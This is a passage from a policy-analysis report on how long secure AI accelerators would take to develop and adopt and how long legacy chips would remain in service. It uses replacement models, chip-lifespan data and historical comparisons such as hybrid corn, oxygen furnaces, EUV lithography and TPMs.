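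This is sound advice, but such bodies would have to be set up, equipped and accepted by both sides. For domestic rules and most exports, governments could skip the step and trust the maker. Rival governments entering a treaty probably could not, and none of the published timelines for new chips includes time for this step.

### How much of this AI can shorten

AI is already changing how long writing and checking take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

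The firmware in a root of trust is a natural next target for proofs, since it is fairly small and a single flaw in it can undermine everything that relies on it. Proofs could also make an open design more convincing to a foreign government, which could run the proof checker itself. But Anthropic's results are about software, and each covers only the property stated. One shows, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, for inputs up to a set size. Such proofs also assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, which a voltage glitch prevents.

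Chip designers use similar methods on circuits, and AI should help there too. In the invented calendar, the stages before tape-out take 22 of the 36 months. If AI halved them, the chip would take 25 months, or 31% less time, which is close to the 32% reduction in the scenario from *Between Spark and Silicon*. If AI did all the design work instantly, manufacture, testing and corrections would still take 14 months. Better verification might also avoid the second round of manufacture, but the factory would need months to make the first chips and build up production.

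Faster checking could help a late security feature more than those totals suggest. If the work between freeze and tape-out took three months instead of six, the company could move the freeze from April to July 2028 without delaying the chip. The circuit that was ready at the end of May could then be included in the product, a year or two earlier than it otherwise would be.

In certification, AI can draft documents and help a company find faults before the laboratory does. NIST is also automating its part of the process. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, describes a standard format for test evidence that computers can check, and a system for submitting it. A demonstration server went live in 2025, and in April 2026 NIST was presenting a plan for wider adoption, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module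 Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026). Hawes's eventual goal of completing validation in days looks plausible for the review of ordinary software, where the evidence is already digital. Hardware may gain least in the laboratory stage, where the H100 spent 17 months or more, because someone still has to drill into an enclosure, glitch a power supply or photograph a chip's layers.

AI may add to the certification laboratories' work for a while, because the tools that help a company fix its firmware also help outsiders find flaws in it. Each urgent fix produces a new version to certify.

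## How long it takes to replace the chips already installed

Older accelerators keep running after secure ones go on sale. Their share of the world's computing capacity falls mostly because makers add new chips, and much less because owners retire old ones. A small remaining share is acceptable for some purposes, but others require the old chips to be gone, or at least under someone's control, which can take far longer.

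### A simple model of replacement

Suppose every chip sold after year 0 is secure. Total capacity grows by a factor G each year, and owners retire a fraction d of the remaining legacy capacity each year. After t years, legacy capacity has shrunk to (1 − d)ᵗ of its original size, while the total has grown to Gᵗ times its original size, so:

legacy share after t years = ((1 − d) ÷ G)ᵗ

The table starts with 100 units of capacity, all of it legacy, and sets d at 10%.

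| Years after the changeover | Legacy units left | Legacy share if G = 2 | Legacy share if G = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 45% | 75% |
| 2 | 81 | 20% | 56% |
| 3 | 73 | 9% | 42% |
| 5 | 59 | 2% | 24% |
| 8 | 43 | 0.2% | 10% |

Legacy chips fall to 9% of total capacity in three years if capacity doubles every year, but take eight years to fall to 10% if it grows by 20% a year. In both cases, 73 of the original 100 units are still running after three years, because growth reduces the old chips' share of capacity without removing any of them.

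The model also assumes that every maker switches at once. If only a fraction s of new capacity is secure, and all chips wear out at the same rate, the insecure share is 1 − s × (1 − legacy share). If half of new capacity is secure (s = 0.5) and G = 2, insecure chips make up 55% of capacity after three years, and their share never falls below 50%. Over those three years, insecure capacity rises from 100 units to 436, because makers add insecure chips much faster than owners retire them. Even at G = 1.2, insecure capacity rises to 123 units.

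Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide just over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. If Nvidia alone adopted a feature and kept that share of sales, nearly 40% of capacity would remain insecure indefinitely. A temporary gap would only delay the transition. If half of new chips were secure for two years and all of them after that, the insecure share at G = 2 would reach 10% about 16 months later than if all new chips were secure from the start.

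A single chipmaker can switch quickly to selling a new generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip sales puts Blackwell at about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of its data-centre computing revenue in the following quarter. But Hopper sales then rose again, and Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips in late 2025, three years after it first shipped them.

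### How fast the installed base is growing

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform as many operations per second. It estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would put the total at roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the capacity sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

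At G = 2.6, legacy chips would fall to half of capacity in about eight months and to 10% in just over two years. Epoch AI's estimates of each generation's share of Nvidia's total capacity from 2017 to 2024 suggest that the model is roughly right. Volta chips made up 93% of capacity in the second quarter of 2020, when Ampere chips arrived. Their share was 50% a year later, 20% after two years and 9% after three, almost exactly the model's path for G = 2. Total capacity was growing somewhat faster, about 2.3-fold a year, but Nvidia kept selling Volta chips for a while, which slowed the fall in their share. By the end of 2024 it was 2%, although about three quarters of Volta's peak capacity remained, under Epoch AI's assumptions about failures.

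Sales of newer chips have already greatly reduced the share of Nvidia's installed capacity that lacks the protections introduced with Hopper. Chips older than Hopper made up 23% of that capacity at the end of 2024. If Nvidia's total has since grown as fast as the world's, and owners have retired 10% of the older chips each year, that share is now between 2% and 3%. Anyone planning to use Hopper's confidential computing therefore has little reason to wait for more old chips to be replaced.

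New silicon would arrive later, when computing capacity may be growing more slowly. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It also saw hints of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Dean (2025), in the *Compute Forecast* published with the AI 2027 scenario, expected the total stock to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. He expected a shortage of factory capacity to then slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If each chip also kept improving by 35% a year, as he assumed for the earlier period, the capacity shipped would still grow about 1.7-fold a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is more pessimistic. It projects that growth in total capacity will fall to 1.25-fold a year by 2031,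 mainly because of bottlenecks in chip-printing machines.

Legacy chips also make up a larger share of installed chips than of computing capacity, because each new chip does more work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in leading systems the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. At those rates, legacy chips would make up 4% of capacity after three years but 18% of the chips. The 18% figure is more relevant to inspectors because they have to visit machines.

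### How long chips stay in service

There is no good public data on when owners retire AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia assume an average life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It also tried averages of three and nine years, which hardly changed the growth of total capacity. But the average life greatly affects how much old hardware remains, as shown by the survival rates for a chip bought just before the changeover.

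| Assumption | Still working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% retire each year | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| Average life of 3 years | 50% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| Average life of 5 years | 91% | 50% | 2% |
| Average life of 9 years | Almost all | Over 99% | 75% |

A constant 10% probably overstates early losses and understates later ones, since machines tend to fail more often as they age. But it is close to what operators have seen in heavy use. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures, which Epoch AI converts to one failure per GPU about every nine years. An older cluster of 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs had one failure per GPU every 2.9 years. Some of these failures were not permanent, so the chips may last longer than these rates suggest.

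The argument about shorter chip lives is mostly about money. Shine's *AI’s US$400b problem* reports that some sceptics put the realistic life of an AI chip at two or three years, and that one analyst expects chips to lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Nvidia replies that owners resell older chips for running trained models and for scientific computing. Both sides could be right, since a chip that is no longer profitable for a leading AI company may still be useful to somebody else.

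Cloud companies assume longer server lives in their accounts. Amazon raised its figure from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and later to six. In January 2025 it cut the figure to five years for some equipment because, according to its 2024 annual report, AI was speeding up change. Meta raised its figure to five and a half years at the same time, and Alphabet used six. These figures determine how quickly a company writes off the cost of a server, but the company may keep using the server after that or sell it.

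The few reports about when cloud companies retire chips suggest that the chips stay in use for many years. The blogger Goedecke cites a February 2026 statement by Amazon's cloud chief that the company had never retired an A100 server, and Google's claim that it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Microsoft withdrew its cloud services based on three older Nvidia chips seven to nine years after the chips launched, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*. Microsoft may have bought some of those chips well after launch, and cloud companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable. Even so, these reports are hard to reconcile with an average working life of three years, and five to eight years seems more likely.

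### Testing the three-to-five-year assumption

The forecasting essay allows three to five years for replacement, and Ansari allows four. The essay's growth rate of 65% a year was too low, because in Dean's forecast that figure covers growth in chip production but not improvements in each chip. If the stock grows 2.25-fold a year, as Dean forecasts, the industry could reproduce its existing capacity in about ten months instead of the essay's 1.4 years.

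The next table applies the model to a range of growth rates, again with 10% of legacy chips retiring each year.

| Annual growth factor | Legacy share after 3 years | After 5 years | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (latest estimate) | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 9% | 2% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 1.65 (the essay's figure) | 16% | 5% | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 1.25 (Europe 2031's forecast for 2031) | 37% | 19% | 7.0 | 14.0 |

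Three to five years is too long an estimate for the legacy share to fall to 10% at today's growth rate, and too short at the rate Europe 2031 forecasts. The right estimate therefore depends on when the secure chips go on sale.

Suppose growth slows from 2.2-fold in 2027 to 1.9-fold in 2028, 1.7-fold in 2029, 1.5-fold in 2030 and 1.25-fold in every later year. If all new chips were secure from January 2027, the legacy share would fall to 10% in January 2030. If they were secure only from January 2030, it would fall to 10% in mid-2036. Shipping secure chips three years later would therefore delay the fall to 10% by more than six years. It would also make the stock of legacy chips at the changeover about seven times as large.

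This is a reason to put a modest security feature into chips early, while the industry is still growing fast. It also means that the longest published estimates may be too short, because they use current growth to estimate how long replacement will take, but replacement would start only after development ends in the 2030s.

### How complete the replacement has to be

Assurance about most frontier training requires a high share of secure chips only at the companies that do it. Those companies also renew their hardware fastest. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate legacy chips would make up 5% of its capacity after two years. They would still be running, because OpenAI rents most of its chips under long contracts that keep them in use for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

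Older chips also drop out of the largest training runs. Epoch AI measured how long after its release each chip was last known to have trained one of the ten largest models of the time. For five designs from the Volta V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. For all the designs it studied, including older ones, the median was 2.7 years. The ends of Petrie and Aarne's range for replacement time, 2.7 to 3.9 years, match these two medians, so their range probably understates how much individual designs vary.

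In that analysis, time is measured from the old chip's release. In the hypothetical schedule for a new accelerator, the last insecure chip ships in January 2029 and the secure chip a year later. The insecure chip would leave frontier training around the end of 2032, a little under three years after the secure one went on sale. It could take longer if growth slowed, because a company with fewer new chips has more reason to keep training on old ones.

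Ruling out a secret project is much harder, because it depends on how much legacy capacity is unaccounted for. The 100,000 H100s needed to train a leading system are about 0.2% of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents in service. If every new chip were secure and 10% of the old ones retired each year, enough old chips would remain after three years for more than 300 projects of that size. The remaining stock would take 59 years to fall below 100,000. If chips last five years on average, as Epoch AI assumes, it would still take about nine years. A government planning a secret project could also make chips last longer by storing them unused.

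A project of that size would fall further behind the frontier every year. But better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so the project could still become more dangerous. A treaty that has to exclude secret projects therefore can't rely on waiting for old chips to wear out.

### Options for the chips that remain

Registering old chips is the cheapest option and could begin before any new hardware exists. Owners would declare each chip's serial number and location, and officials would compare the declarations with the makers' sales records. Suppose a maker has sold 4 million chips of one type, owners register 3.7 million, and there is proof that another 200,000 were destroyed. Officials would then know to look for the remaining 100,000, which are enough for a large training run.

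Ordinary breakdowns make this harder. If a tenth of chips fail each year, the owner of 100,000 could report 10,000 dead each year and secretly sell some that still work. Officials would need to collect the broken chips, or at least see them destroyed. Any register of installed chips would also be incomplete from the start. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which is consistent with large-scale smuggling. At about $35,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, the difference would pay for around 90,000 H100s.

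Owners could confine registered old chips by keeping them at declared sites and removing the fast network connections between servers. The chips could still run models but would be poorly suited to large training runs. Many older chips move to running models anyway, and inspectors can check cables more easily than software. But an owner who expelled the inspectors could reconnect the servers, perhaps within weeks. Confined chips could also still help with training, because one model can generate data for training another. Dean expected a leading AI company to use about a fifth of its computing to generate such data by the end of 2027.

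Retrofitting chips with firmware or sealed enclosures lets owners keep using them for training. It works best where ownership is concentrated, and agreements with five companies would cover 71% of capacity. If those companies retrofitted everything they owned at the changeover, the unprotected share at G = 2.6 would be about 3.5% after two years instead of 12%. The other 29% of today's stock is still about 15 million H100-equivalents, spread among many owners. Companies are also unlikely to pay for elaborate enclosures around chips they expect to replace in two years.

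Retiring chips is the only option that permanently removes the capacity, provided somebody destroys them. Otherwise they may pass from a large cloud company to a small buyer who is harder to monitor. Buying chips back to destroy them becomes cheaper as they age. Epoch AI assumes that GPU prices fall by 30% a year, so a $30,000 chip would be worth about $10,000 after three years and $5,000 after five. Four million H100s that cost $120 billion new would cost about $30 billion to buy back after three years and $12 billion after five, excluding those already retired by then.

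The computing power lost by scrapping legacy chips depends on how fast the world's capacity is growing. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year (G = 2.6), scrapping every legacy chip after three years would remove 4% of it, which the industry would replace in about 16 days. At G = 1.2, it would remove 42%, which would take three years to replace. Governments would probably accept a 4% loss for the sake of a treaty but refuse a 42% loss.

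For a treaty, the most practical course would be to register chips immediately, retrofit the large sites that still train models, confine the rest, and buy chips back for destruction once they are a few years old. Registration is the most urgent step because each resale makes a chip harder to trace.

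## How fast costly industrial technologies have spread

Chipmakers could in principle switch all their new chips to secure designs on a single date, but without a law requiring it, they would do so only if it were profitable. In the best-documented cases of businesses choosing to adopt expensive equipment, a technology took from about four years to well over ten to go from 10% to 90% of its market. The technologies that spread quickly nearly always made money for their buyers, which most AI security hardware doesn't yet do.

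### The S-shaped curve

Few buyers take up a new technology at first, because they don't know whether it works. Others copy them once it does, and the pace slows again when only reluctant buyers remain. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described this pattern with the logistic formula:

P = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of the market at time t, and K is the ceiling at which the share finally settles. The slope b sets how fast the share rises, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

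ln(P ÷ (K − P)) = a + bt

Two dated shares are therefore enough to estimate the slope, if the ceiling is known. When P is 10% of the ceiling, P ÷ (K − P) is 1/9, and when P is 90% of the ceiling it is 9. Between those points the left side rises by ln 9 − ln(1/9), or 4.39, so:

years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 ÷ b

Farmers in Iowa planted 6% of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90% in 1940. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of adoption rose from −2.75 to 2.20 in those five years, or 0.99 per year. At that rate, adoption takes 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

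Griliches treated the logistic curve as a convenient summary and found each ceiling by trying values until the points lay on a straight line. A forecaster cannot do this early in adoption, because the same few points fit very different ceilings. If a security feature goes from 2% to 8% of the market in two years, a ceiling of 100% implies a share of 43% three years later, while a ceiling of 20% implies 18%. The lower ceiling might apply if only banks, hospitals and defence customers wanted the feature.

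Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* gives several reasons why real adoption curves depart from the formula. Suppliers may not keep up with demand, the new technology improves as people use it, and makers of the older product may improve theirs too.

### What Griliches and Mansfield found

Hybrid corn reached different parts of the United States at different times because breeders had to develop a separate variety for each area. Griliches (1960) found in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit, and that farmers then switched fastest where they gained most. Hybrids yielded about 15–20% more everywhere, so farmers gained more on good land than on poor land. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids leveled off at 30–60% of the acreage because they were unprofitable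 on the worst fields.

Suppliers mostly determined when adoption of hybrid corn began, and buyers determined how fast it spread and how widely it was eventually used. The development estimates for secure accelerators address only when adoption could begin. Its speed and eventual extent depend on how much the security features are worth to the companies that buy chips.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve innovations spread among firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. All but one required heavy equipment, according to Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*. The time until half of the larger firms had begun to use an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8 years.

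Companies can take years to rely on a technology after they start using it. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, reported that about 15 years passed before all the major US railways had started using diesel locomotives. Within the 30 railways he examined, diesels took nine years on average to go from 10% to 90% of a railway's locomotives. Six railways did it in three or four years, and three took 14 or more. By Mansfield's first measure, a cloud company that offered one type of secure server would count as an adopter.

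Mansfield explained most of the differences in speed with two variables. The first, π, is the payback time that firms in the industry normally required, divided by the payback time of the innovation. A π of 2 means that the innovation paid for itself twice as fast as it had to. The second, S, is the initial investment as a percentage of the average firm's assets. For steel, his equation was:

b = −0.52 + 0.53π − 0.027S

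Stokey prints the last coefficient as 0.27, but only 0.027 reproduces the gaps between industries that Mansfield reported in 1965. The next table applies the equation to an investment worth 0.5% of a steel firm's assets.

| Profitability, π | Slope, b | Years from 10% to 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 4 |

Profitability strongly affects how fast an innovation spreads. The size of the investment matters less, though raising it to 5% of assets would lengthen the spread from 17 years to 31. At a π of 1, where the innovation only just meets the firm's usual requirement, the slope is slightly below zero, so the innovation does not spread.

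The equation fits the data almost perfectly, but Mansfield estimated six numbers, including a separate constant for each industry, from only twelve innovations, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimates also depend somewhat on one unusual case, the tin can in brewing. The direction of both effects is believable, and Griliches found the same effect of profit in farming, but the equation isn't reliable enough to calculate when secure AI chips would be adopted.

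Mansfield also tested whether innovations spread faster in growing industries, and slower where they would make durable equipment obsolete. Both effects had the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant. Growth can still be important in replacing old AI chips, because Mansfield measured how soon firms first used a technology, not how much of their capacity used it. Growth may do little to make a firm try a technology sooner, but once the firm has chosen it, growth quickly raises that share.

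### Why country averages look so slow

Studies of whole countries have found much longer times. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries had adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. It also found that newer technologies were adopted sooner after invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones, and found an average of 41 years.

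Those averages don't predict well how quickly secure accelerators would spread. They measure the delay before a technology reaches a country, and many of the countries couldn't afford it for most of that time. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and they buy the newest chips within months of their release.

The research is more useful for understanding what happens after a technology arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) uses data on 25 technologies in 139 countries to separate when a technology arrives from how intensively people then use it. The World Intellectual Property Organization study found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies did not follow a logistic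 curve when measured by intensity of use. If a treaty depended on small owners in many countries activating secure hardware, some could therefore take much longer than the largest companies' purchases would suggest.

### Oxygen furnaces in steel

A steelworks in Linz, Austria, opened the first commercial basic oxygen furnace in 1952. This type of furnace blows pure oxygen into molten iron and makes a batch of steel in about 40 minutes, while the older open-hearth furnace took eight hours or more. The new furnace also cost less to build and needed fewer workers, so a company adding capacity had good reason to choose it.

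The usual measure of adoption is the share of a country's steel that the furnaces produced.

| Year | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 12% | 3% |
| 1965 | 55% | 17% |
| 1970 | 79% | 48% |

Japan was making more than half its steel in oxygen furnaces about six years before the United States was. American companies had built many open-hearth furnaces in the 1950s. These still worked and their owners had already paid for them, so replacing one made financial sense only if the new furnace saved enough to cover its whole cost. Japan's steel output rose from 22 million tonnes in 1960 to 93 million in 1970, and oxygen furnaces accounted for the entire increase. Output from all other furnaces was about 19.5 million tonnes in both years, because electric furnaces grew as open hearths closed. American output rose by only a third, so switching to oxygen furnaces required companies to abandon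 much more working equipment.

Oxygen furnaces levelled off at just over 80% of Japanese steel and a little over 60% of American steel, because electric furnaces, which melt scrap, kept part of the market. The rise from 10% to 90% of these levels took about nine years in Japan and eleven in the United States. Assuming a ceiling of 100% instead would give about 13 years in both countries.

AI computing capacity resembles Japanese steel much more than American steel, and it has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, far faster than Japan's roughly 15%. If buyers wanted secure accelerators, their old equipment would slow adoption very little while that growth lasted.

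### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, an example closer to the AI industry, took 12 to 13 years to go from the first demonstration machines to volume production. It prints the smallest features on leading chips. Only ASML makes the machines, and each costs well over $100 million. ASML delivered two demonstration machines to research centres in 2006 and began shipping pre-production models to chipmakers in 2010. Samsung started volume production with EUV in 2018, and TSMC did so in 2019.

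The main obstacle was the light source, which fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. For years its light was too weak to print wafers at a profitable speed, and ASML did not demonstrate the required 250 watts until 2017. Chipmakers wanted the technology well before then. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and promised about €1.4 billion for its research.

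EUV spread quickly once the machines worked. One measure is the share of TSMC's wafer revenue that comes from its 5- and 3-nanometre processes, which all use EUV.

| Year | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 8% |
| 2021 | 19% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 39% |
| 2024 | 52% |

Those figures slightly understate adoption because some of TSMC's 7-nanometre processes also use EUV. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the slope between 2020 and 2024 implies that adoption takes about seven years to rise from 10% to 90%. New chip generations drove the increase, since customers who wanted the newest process got EUV with it. Even a rich and well-informed company can adopt a technology years late. Intel had supported EUV research since the 1990s but did not begin volume production with it until 2023.

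Tamper-proof accelerators could follow a similar course. Building an enclosure that lets heat escape but that a state's laboratory can't break into is an unsolved engineering problem, as the EUV light source once was. The light source took a long time to develop despite the money and demand behind it, and the tamper-proof enclosure has much less of both. This history fits the long estimates for tamper-proof chips better than the idea that a few years of development are enough for the strongest protection.

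### Liquid cooling in AI data centres

Liquid cooling shows how fast AI companies can change the equipment around their chips. Google began cooling its TPUs with liquid in 2018, but most operators continued to use air. The market-research firm TrendForce estimated in 2025 that liquid cooling's share of AI data centres would rise from 14% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% would take only about four years. This estimate is rough because it relies on two data points, the second of which was a forecast.

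Nvidia's products determined how quickly data centers adopted liquid cooling. Its NVL72 rack, announced in March 2024, packs 72 Blackwell GPUs so closely together that it gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, far more than fans can comfortably remove. Buyers had to install pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. Microsoft developed units that stand beside the racks and pass the liquid's heat to the air, so it could put liquid-cooled chips in older buildings. Operators made these expensive changes because the fastest chips required them.

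Security hardware could also benefit from being bundled with equipment that buyers want. If Nvidia built a tamper-evident case into its best rack, most large buyers would take the case along with the rack. Bundling would do much less to get buyers to turn security features on. Owners of an NVL72 have to use its cooling because the rack can't run without it. Every H100 comes with circuits for confidential computing, but many owners leave them off because the chip serves their purposes just as well without them.

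### Where AI chips differ from steel and corn

Hybrid corn's adoption curve was so smooth because many thousands of farmers decided separately whether to plant it. Most AI computing capacity, by contrast, comes from one supplier and belongs to five owners. Decisions by a few companies could therefore take a security feature from almost no adoption to most of the market in one or two large steps, or keep it near zero for years. Forecasting adoption requires predicting what those companies will do, and a curve fitted to earlier data is little help with that.

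Short chip generations also favour faster adoption. A steel company that had just built an open-hearth furnace might keep it for decades, whereas a cloud company orders new accelerators every year. Few industries have larger buyers than AI hardware, and Mansfield's later review of his field, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that large firms tend to adopt sooner than small ones when the innovation is equally profitable to both.

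The same review suggests that innovations spread more slowly when they demand new knowledge from their users and when several organisations have to coordinate. Attestation for export control needs both new knowledge and coordination, because the chipmaker, the cloud company and a government office all have to take part, whereas a steel company that wanted cheaper steel could adopt the oxygen furnace on its own.

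The larger difference is profit, because a location check or a treaty monitor does not make a chip faster or cheaper to run. Its π, Mansfield's measure of profitability, is close to zero, far below anything he studied, and his equation gives a clearly negative slope. The exact number means little so far outside his data, but companies do not usually buy equipment that earns them nothing.

Some features would bring a financial return. If a company buys 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, enclosures that add 2% to the price would cost it $60 million. If it normally expects to recover an investment in three years, a π of 1.5 requires a benefit of $30 million a year. An enclosure would provide that benefit by cutting the yearly chance that a $3 billion model is stolen by one percentage point. A leading developer might well believe that an enclosure does this. But most developers rent their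 chips, so the cloud company would pay for the enclosure and have to charge its customers for it.

Adoption can also speed up when buyers' circumstances change. Stokey describes how slowly US farmers replaced horses with tractors. Tractors were on sale from 1910 and their quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, yet few farmers bought them in that decade. Purchases rose gradually, then faster when farm wages climbed from the mid-1930s, because tractors saved labour that had become expensive. Adoption of secure accelerators could similarly speed up after a serious theft of an AI model, or if a government approved exports only of chips that report their location. Either event could make ordinary chips more costly to own, even if the security features stayed the same.

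The argument from profit applies least to firmware, because a location update costs so little per chip that even a small benefit might justify it. A supplier can also create that benefit by making access to scarce chips depend on enrolment, as Nvidia does by requiring some cloud companies to enrol in Fleet Intelligence.

### How the comparison changes the forecast

A forecaster using history must decide which past technologies are similar enough to compare, and this choice can matter more than any later calculation. Suppose a secure accelerator goes on sale in January 2030, accounts for 10% of shipments a year later, and eventually takes the whole market. The next table gives the dates if its share then rises as fast as that of each comparison technology.

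| Comparison | Years from 10% to 90% | Half of shipments | 90% of shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's change from Hopper to Blackwell | Under 1 | Mid-2031 | Late 2031 |
| Liquid cooling in AI data centres | 4 | January 2033 | January 2035 |
| EUV at TSMC | 7 | Mid-2034 | January 2038 |
| Diesels within an average US railway | 9 | Mid-2035 | January 2040 |
| Oxygen furnaces in the United States | 11 | Mid-2036 | January 2042 |
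| Mansfield's steel equation, with π at 1.5 | 17 | Mid-2039 | January 2048 |

The date for reaching 90% varies by about 16 years between rows, although every row assumes the same chip and launch date. The first row is the right comparison if Nvidia makes the feature standard in a flagship chip and buyers have no alternative, but its figure comes from only two quarters of one company's sales. Liquid cooling and EUV are better guides if factories or data centres also have to change. Railways and steelworks are the closest comparison if each owner decides separately and the old equipment still works well.

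The table also assumes that the first 10% of adoption takes only a year. EUV took about ten years to go from the first pre-production machines to 10%, and the same delay here would push every date back by nine years. Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years for a retrofit, but only up to the first deployment at a leading data centre, which is earlier still than 10% adoption. Even if their estimate is right, most of the industry could still lack enclosures ten years later.

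All the comparisons share a bias because they involve only technologies that succeeded. Researchers can trace an adoption curve only for a technology that enough people adopted, and an invention that a few companies tried and dropped rarely leaves any data. Each of Mansfield's twelve innovations eventually reached all the firms he followed, and the large cross-country datasets cover only major technologies.

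Chipmakers planned to move to silicon wafers 450 millimetres across, but no factory ever switched. The programme in which Intel, Samsung and TSMC supported EUV was also meant to help ASML build machines for these wafers, which would have held more than twice as many chips as the standard 300-millimetre ones and were expected to lower costs. Chipmakers formed a consortium and expected production by the end of the decade, but ASML suspended its work in 2013 and the consortium ended a few years later. An estimate made in 2012 of how fast the wafers would spread, based on past changes in wafer size, would have looked reasonable but been wrong.

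Studying only the technologies that spread can make fast adoption look much more likely than it is. Suppose ten technologies are proposed and four eventually spread, three of them to half the market within ten years. The chance of reaching half the market in ten years is 75% among the four that spread, but 30% among all ten. The ten also have no median time to half the market, because most never reached it.

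Nobody has counted failures well enough to give a reliable failure rate for costly industrial equipment, but the chance of failure clearly differs across types of AI security hardware. Firmware attestation already runs on chips that customers have bought. Sealed enclosures for accelerators have prototypes but little funding and few committed buyers. The 450-millimetre wafer had much stronger backing in 2012 and still was not adopted. If owners are free to refuse an enclosure, the chance that it never spreads deserves at least as much attention as how long adoption would take.

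## How earlier secure hardware was adopted

Security chips for computers and phones are a closer comparison than furnaces or lithography machines because, like secure AI hardware, they add cost without making anything faster. Manufacturers have often installed them quickly, but owners have ignored them. By 2011, more than 500 million PCs contained a security chip that most companies had never turned on. CHERI, a processor design that blocks a large class of software attacks, has had trouble even reaching the market. Research on it began in 2010, and in early 2026 most interested companies were still evaluating it or building prototypes.

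### Trusted Platform Modules

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip, or a protected part of a larger one, that stores a computer's secret keys and records fingerprints of the software that starts the computer. It can sign those fingerprints so that an outsider can check them, which means PCs could do a form of attestation long before AI accelerators could. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, published the specification in the early 2000s.

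PC makers soon fitted TPMs to nearly all business machines. In September 2011, *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs* (Wilson, 2011) reported that when a speaker at a conference sponsored by the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked a room full of the technology's supporters to stand if they believed it was ready to deploy, nobody stood.

At about that time, Steven Sprague, whose company Wave Systems specialised in TPMs, estimated that no more than 1–2% of the chips were in use, according to Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*. He had an interest in describing a large untapped market, and nobody could count how many were in use. But the two big deployments he named in 2011, at PricewaterhouseCoopers and BASF, totalled only about 165,000 machines, or 0.03% of the PCs with the chip.

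Many companies didn't know they owned TPMs. Sprague said he had to explain this on nine out of ten visits. Those that knew had to configure the chips and connect them to their other systems, often without adequate instructions. An analyst at the research firm Gartner thought there was a more basic problem, which was that the technology suited locked-down office PCs at a time when staff were starting to choose their own devices.

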